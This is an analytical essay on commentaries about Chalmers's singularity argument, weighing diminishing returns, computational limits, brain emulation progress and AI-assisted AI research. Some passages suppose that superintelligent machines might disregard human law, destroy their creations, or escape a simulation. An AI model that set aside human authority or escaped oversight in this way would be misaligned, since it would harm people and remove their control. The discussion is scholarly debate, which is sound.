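By Awret's account, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn held in *More Splodge than Singularity?* (2012) that information is intrinsically contextual, which makes it harder to improve the definition of intelligence. Chalmers takes Nunn's main concern to be culture. The same signal can carry different information in different settings. A raised hand, for example, is a bid at an auction and a request to speak in a classroom, and someone who knew neither custom would learn little from seeing it.

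A machine therefore needs access to the context, which Chalmers can supply in the way he proposes in reply to Heylighen. Language models already interpret a word by the words around it, and they have learned many customs from their training text. Nunn's point about definitions is stronger, since a test of intelligence that suits one culture may mislead in another. Chalmers's second version of the argument avoids most of that difficulty by replacing intelligence with specific capacities such as programming.

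### Copying the brain closely enough

In *The Singularity Wager* (2012), the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected to emulation on grounds of complexity. According to Awret, he denied that simulations can come arbitrarily close to microphysical processes. He found neither the emulation argument nor the evolutionary argument a convincing reason to expect AI soon. The brain may be too complex for people to emulate in the time Chalmers allows, and if evolution needed comparable complexity to produce intelligence, people may not manage to repeat that either. Plotnitsky suggested that an exact copy of a human being might require rerunning the history of the universe from the beginning.

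Chalmers answers that a simulation only has to approximate the behaviour of the brain's essential components, with errors no larger than the background noise and ordinary fluctuations in a real brain. The upload would then behave in a way the person might have, even if it did not always do what the person would have done.

This is the right standard because no practical simulation could follow a system exactly for long if small errors in it double at each step. After twenty steps, an error of one part in a million would be as large as the quantity being measured, and making the initial measurement twice as accurate would add only one more step. But real brains are subject to random disturbances too, and a person doesn't stop being intelligent because their neurons fire slightly differently.

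But by adopting this standard, Chalmers gives up some of the support that physics seemed to offer. A simulation that tracked every particle would include whatever matters for intelligence. Engineers who leave details out need to know which ones are essential, and Greenfield thought neuroscientists lacked this knowledge.

Chalmers thinks it more than likely that people will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well by the end of this century. He adds a second century for the remaining structure inside neurons and the brain's large-scale architecture, and a third for the body and its environment, which puts a complete emulation at around 2300. He admits that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". He also thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100, so he must have based that prediction on faster progress or on some route other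 than emulation.

Brain mapping is still at an early stage. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project released a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

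The step from worm to fly was an increase by a factor of about 460 in 38 years, or one doubling every 4.3 years. At the same rate, biologists would map the wiring of a human brain in about 2107. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and this forecast covers only wiring, but it suggests that Chalmers's first century is a reasonable guess.

Wiring alone is not enough to simulate a brain fully, as Greenfield would have predicted. Four decades after the worm's wiring was mapped, researchers still have no simulation that reproduces all of its behaviour. However, in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model of the fly's brain from little more than its wiring and the type of signal each neuron sends. They gave every neuron the same simple equation and left out learning, yet the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that make a fly feed when it tastes sugar. Researchers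 can therefore make some progress by approximating function, as Chalmers hoped, but a model that cannot learn leaves out the feature that Greenfield emphasised.

Machine learning has produced highly capable AI without copying a brain. Chalmers listed it in 2010 as a possible route, and its success supports the equivalence premise far better than any work on flies and mice. The premise could therefore be true even if Greenfield and Plotnitsky were right about emulation. Chalmers also considered that emulated brains might come first and help people find a better way to make AI. Instead, machine-learning programs now do most of the neuron tracing for the wiring maps. Today's AI systems show that much of what people call intelligence does not require a brain's chemistry, but they leave open whether consciousness does, and Greenfield could still say that they understand nothing.

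## McDermott, Bringsjord, Aleksander, Hanson and Prinz on how far machine intelligence can rise

A machine as intelligent as a human would confirm only the first of Chalmers's premises. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, allowed that there might one day be hundreds of machines more intelligent than any human, but he saw little reason to think that AI++, a machine as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice, was possible. Because of a misunderstanding between McDermott and the editors, the journal printed a faulty draft of his commentary, and he posted a corrected version on his Yale web page.

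### Gains that add up to a limit

McDermott called Chalmers's argument unsound because each machine could be more intelligent than the one that built it without producing an intelligence explosion. If each improvement is smaller than the last by a fixed proportion, the total gain approaches a limit. Suppose the first AI+ exceeds its creator by 1/2 of some unit of intelligence, the next machine adds 1/4, the one after that adds 1/8, and so on. The total gain rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 but never reaches 1.

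Heylighen made a similar point with square roots. Taking square roots repeatedly, starting from 100, gives 10, 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33, approaching 1. His series falls, but starting from 0.01 gives a rising series (0.1, 0.32, 0.56, 0.75) with the same limit. Feeding a process its own output can therefore lead to a standstill as easily as to an explosion.

Chalmers replies that McDermott overlooked the definitions. Chalmers defines δ as the amount by which the first AI+ exceeds its creator, and he counts a later machine as the next in the sequence only if it exceeds its own creator by at least δ. In McDermott's series, δ is 1/2 and the second gain is only 1/4, so the second machine does not count and the sequence stops after one step. If every gain is at least δ, then n generations add at least n × δ, which eventually passes any limit.

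This answers the charge of unsound reasoning, but a definition doesn't show that machines will improve. Someone who expects shrinking gains can instead deny the step claiming that each machine in the sequence will build another that is better by δ. Chalmers accepts that this step is open to question. It depends on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems can design proportionately more intelligent successors, and McDermott's formal point gives no reason to believe or doubt that thesis.

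### Methods that run out

McDermott also argued that no method of improving AI can keep working forever. According to Awret, he doubted that direct programming or artificial evolution was extendible, and he thought hardware breakthroughs were too discontinuous and unpredictable to count on.

McDermott tried to prove part of this with complexity theory. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for a large family of "NP-complete" problems, such as finding the best timetable for a big school. He defined an extendible method as one whose successive programs solve larger and larger problems of this kind quickly. If the computer scientists are right, no such method exists. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Singularity Institute, answered that an intelligence explosion requires only programs that vastly outperform humans, who cannot solve these problems quickly either.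 McDermott agreed when Muehlhauser sent him this reply.

Chalmers replies that extendible methods matter only for the step from AI to AI+, where a small, finite improvement is enough. He expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing better methods, and never thought that one method would lead all the way to AI++. He distinguishes "hill-climbing", in which designers make one small improvement after another and get stuck once no small change helps, from "hill-leaping", in which they notice a promising design some distance away and go straight to it.

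Chalmers is right that McDermott attached the objection to the wrong premise. But a similar worry applies to a succession of methods, which can run out just as a single method can. Chalmers answers that evolution is unlikely to have come close to exhausting the space of possible minds. This is a good reason to think that much better minds are possible, but it doesn't show that each generation of machines could find a way to produce the next.

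Chalmers also has a fallback argument that does not require better minds. He says a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years would be at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this being would have to work 158 million times as fast as the whole project did. Thinking could perhaps speed up that much, but most of the project's money went on plants for enriching uranium and making plutonium, which would still have taken time to build. The argument works best for tasks such as mathematics and programming, which need little besides thought.

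### Bringsjord's computational classes

Selmer Bringsjord argues that this rise is impossible in principle. Computer scientists rank machines by which problems they can solve given unlimited time and memory. Bringsjord labels the class of Turing machines, which includes ordinary computers, M2. A hypothetical "super-Turing" machine, in class M3, could do something no M2 machine can, which is to tell for every possible program whether it will eventually stop or run forever. As Chalmers presents the commentary, Bringsjord's main argument is that M2 systems can never create M3 systems, so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI will never reach AI++. Bringsjord adds that humans are in M3 while AI can only be in M2, in which case AI would never reach even the human level.

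Chalmers replies to the main argument by saying that intelligence in the everyday sense does not depend on computational class. If humans are in M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of that class. AI++ could therefore be an M2 system. Chalmers also argues that an M2 system might be able to create an M3 one. The mathematical result covers only a system working with its own internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can carry out, an M2 AI could send instructions to a laboratory to build a device that uses them, much as people who cannot fly build aircraft.

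Chalmers replies that Bringsjord's commentary does not argue for the claim about humans. Elsewhere Bringsjord has appealed to Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Some philosophers conclude that humans surpass every such system because humans can see that the statement is true. But they can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and nobody has shown that people could know that about a system complex enough to match their own reasoning. Chalmers's last reply is that if humans are in M3, some natural process puts them there, and engineers could use it too. This extends his earlier answer to people who think the brain is non-computational.

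The first reply is enough to defeat the main argument, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and never said that AI++ must solve problems no Turing machine can. The last reply is weaker because it shows only that M3 machines would be possible. Engineers might need longer than Chalmers allows to identify an unknown physical process and learn to control it.

### Aleksander on self-knowledge

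Igor Aleksander, an emeritus professor of neural systems engineering at Imperial College London, thought the state of AI in 2012 showed that human-level AI was far off. He also held that nobody could design a system more intelligent than humans without complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers answered that the state of AI in 2012 might count against predictions that human-level AI would arrive within years or decades, but hardly against a prediction that it would arrive within centuries. He denied that designers need complete self-knowledge. They could copy a brain by brute force and then study the copy, or they could use machine learning or artificial evolution to reach intelligence by a quite different route.

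Machine learning has since supported Chalmers's view, because engineers have built models without a complete psychology of humans or of the models themselves. They choose a network's general structure and a training procedure, and the training sets billions of numbers. The engineers only partly understand how these numbers produce the model's behavior, and they often discover what a model can do by testing it.

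According to Awret, Aleksander also claimed that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which Chalmers does not discuss. The possibility of training by trial and error does not rule this out, because a method can work without anyone understanding it and still yield less each time.

### Hanson on ordinary growth

Robin Hanson agreed with Chalmers's conclusion but thought it too weak to be worth a long argument. In his blog post *Chalmers Reply #2*, he describes his commentary as mostly a complaint that Chalmers "didn't say much beyond what we should have already known". Hanson argued that people had been getting more capable for a very long time, and that if this trend continued, it would bring superintelligence within a few centuries anyway.

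One of his trends was the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores by about three points a decade in rich countries. Chalmers calculated that at this rate scores would rise 90 points in 300 years, so the average person would then score 190 by today's standards. That would reach the level of AI+, but the gain would be far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse. Even this projection is generous, because scores have stopped rising or begun to fall in several rich countries, including Norway and Denmark.

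Hanson's better evidence was economic. He estimated that the number of foragers doubled about every 100,000 years, the number of farmers about every 1,000 years, and the world economy about every 15 years in the last century. With another jump of similar size, the economy would double every two or three months. Chalmers objected that Hanson expected centuries of future growth to match the growth of the last 100,000 years, and that "he gives no argument for this enormous speed-up".

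That is unfair to Hanson, since the pattern of past jumps is an argument, although two jumps are weak evidence for a third. His argument may not depend on a third. On his figures, human capacity doubled about once between 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, about five times under farming and more than ten times since. At one doubling every 15 years, it would double 20 more times in the next three centuries, about as many times as in the past 100,000 years.

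Hanson, though, was measuring the capacity of civilisation as a whole. He thought this mattered most for curing diseases or ending poverty, and he may have been right, but Chalmers's conclusion is about individual systems. A population a thousand times larger would have a larger economy even if no one in it were any cleverer. A growth trend also doesn't show what causes it. If machines that design better machines drove the next jump, Hanson's extrapolation would be describing the effect of Chalmers's explosion on growth.

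The two also disagreed about how people should deal with more capable successors. Hanson compared the problem to ordinary conflict between generations and proposed strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, so that older generations could save for retirement and pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties. Chalmers replied that humans might have too little to offer far more powerful machines, which might also have little reason to respect human law. Hanson answered in a later blog post, *When Is “Soon”?*, that Chalmers was assuming one machine would suddenly leap ahead. If growth merely speeds up, he argued, neighbouring generations may still be roughly equal in power and can manage their conflicts as their ancestors did. He concluded that "within centuries" is too vague, and that what matters is how fast AI improves compared with everything else. His objection works against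 an argument based on the date alone, but contracts between neighbouring machine generations would not necessarily protect humans, who might be many generations behind.

### Prinz on simulated worlds

Jesse Prinz started from Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that if advanced civilisations run many simulations containing people, then simulated people far outnumber unsimulated people, and any given person is probably simulated. Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably happened already and its products are simulating us. These superintelligent creators would probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and threatened them. If we are not simulated, he thought, we will probably destroy ourselves first through disease, weapons or environmental damage.

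Chalmers has some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but thinks most simulations would run unobserved. Scientists already leave simulations running overnight and look at the statistics in the morning, and superintelligent beings might run millions of universes in the same way. He expects the danger of a simulated intelligence getting out to be greatest when somebody watches and interacts with the simulation, so the creators could leave most simulations alone.

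This, like Prinz's prediction, is guesswork about how unknown beings behave. Chalmers's argument does not depend on who is right, because he claims only that there will be AI++ absent defeaters. Destruction by our creators or by our own weapons is a catastrophe and so counts as a defeater. Prinz's first scenario even assumes that superintelligence exists somewhere.

### The superteacher

Chalmers regretted that none of these commentaries examined the proportionality thesis closely. He thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

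Chalmers himself supplied a good test case, which he got from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Those activities include teaching teachers, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion." This argument has the same form as I. J. Good's original argument about machines, but hardly anyone would believe it. Chalmers points out that we may be unable to produce a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The limits of the human brain may also bring diminishing returns.

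The parody shows that the form of Good's argument doesn't guarantee its conclusion. A defender has to explain why designing AI is different from teaching. The obvious answer is that an AI designer can change the learner itself, while a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain. That removes one source of diminishing returns, but there are others.

### Thorstad on diminishing returns

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the assumption that growth would continue for long enough afterwards. Among other arguments, he warns against extrapolation. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion.

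He sharply criticizes Chalmers's use of Alan Turing as evidence that small differences in ability lead to much better designs. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before others had made the easy discoveries, so his success is weak evidence about later stages. Many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. It is also unclear whether the difference between Turing and an average person was small, or whether the machines he designed could design anything. These criticisms leave the thesis with almost no direct evidence from the target article.

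Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain, replacing human researchers with machines will not remove it.

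A formula that Thorstad takes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helps to show how much this matters. The rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that design effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence, and that the machine starts at 1 unit and initially gains 1 unit a year. The time it takes to become 100 times as intelligent then depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

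| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Growth | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion | faster than exponential | 1 year |
| stays the same | exponential | 4.6 years |
| rises in proportion | steady | 99 years |
| rises with the square | slower and slower | 5,000 years |

Thorstad spends much of his paper on the first case, which Bostrom defends. Chalmers does not need that case, but he does need something like the second. In the last two cases there is no ceiling of the kind McDermott described, but superintelligence does not arrive "within decades". Diminishing returns can therefore defeat Chalmers's argument without stopping growth.

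The most important reply is that more researchers can make up for harder problems. Thorstad cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the research needed to keep doubling the power of computer chips grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over that period, and each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. Better chips did not produce more human engineers, but a chip twice as powerful might run twice as many AI researchers, which would far outweigh the extra 14%. Thorstad acknowledges that Tom Davidson and David Roodman already include falling research productivity in their models of explosive growth.

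His answer has to rely on bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Building chip factories, building power stations and running experiments all take time. This is a strong reason to doubt an explosion over a weekend, but a weaker reason to doubt one over decades, because companies can build many factories in that time.

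Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But on the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A steady gain in points is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning, so the choice of scale is a problem for Thorstad, as it was for Chalmers. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. In March 2025 the research organisation METR offered one, the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. However, companies greatly increased their spending on computing power over those years, so the trend does not show that progress would continue at that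 rate with constant effort.

### AI systems that do AI research

In 2012 neither Chalmers nor his commentators could observe AI systems helping to build their successors. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that uses the company's Gemini language models to propose programs and keeps the ones that score best. It sped up one important calculation in Gemini's own training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

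The AlphaEvolve result does not refute Aleksander, who by Awret's account denied only that machines would soon design machines as well as people do. It also does not show that gains compound. The difference between 23% and 1% implies that the calculation took only about a twentieth of the training time, so the rest of the process limited the overall gain. AlphaEvolve made training faster without making the resulting model more intelligent, and one saving does not indicate whether the next will be larger or smaller.

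Counting the research tasks that AI agents can complete would not settle the matter either. If a company's agents completed 25% of the tasks its staff gave them one year and 50% the next, that rate could double only once more, so it could not measure explosive growth. If agents instantly finished work that had taken half of a project's time, the project would go only twice as fast. If that share were 90%, the project would go ten times as fast, and at 99% it would go a hundred times as fast. Modest effects now could therefore be followed by very large ones later, provided that nothing else, such as the supply of chips for experiments, holds the work back.

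If companies have to spend more and more on computing power for each improvement of the same size, Thorstad's fishing pond is a good description of AI research. Evidence for the proportionality thesis would require measuring, across several successive models, how much each one contributed to the next and how much computing power and human work were also used. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, researchers could measure each model's contribution with far less human work involved.
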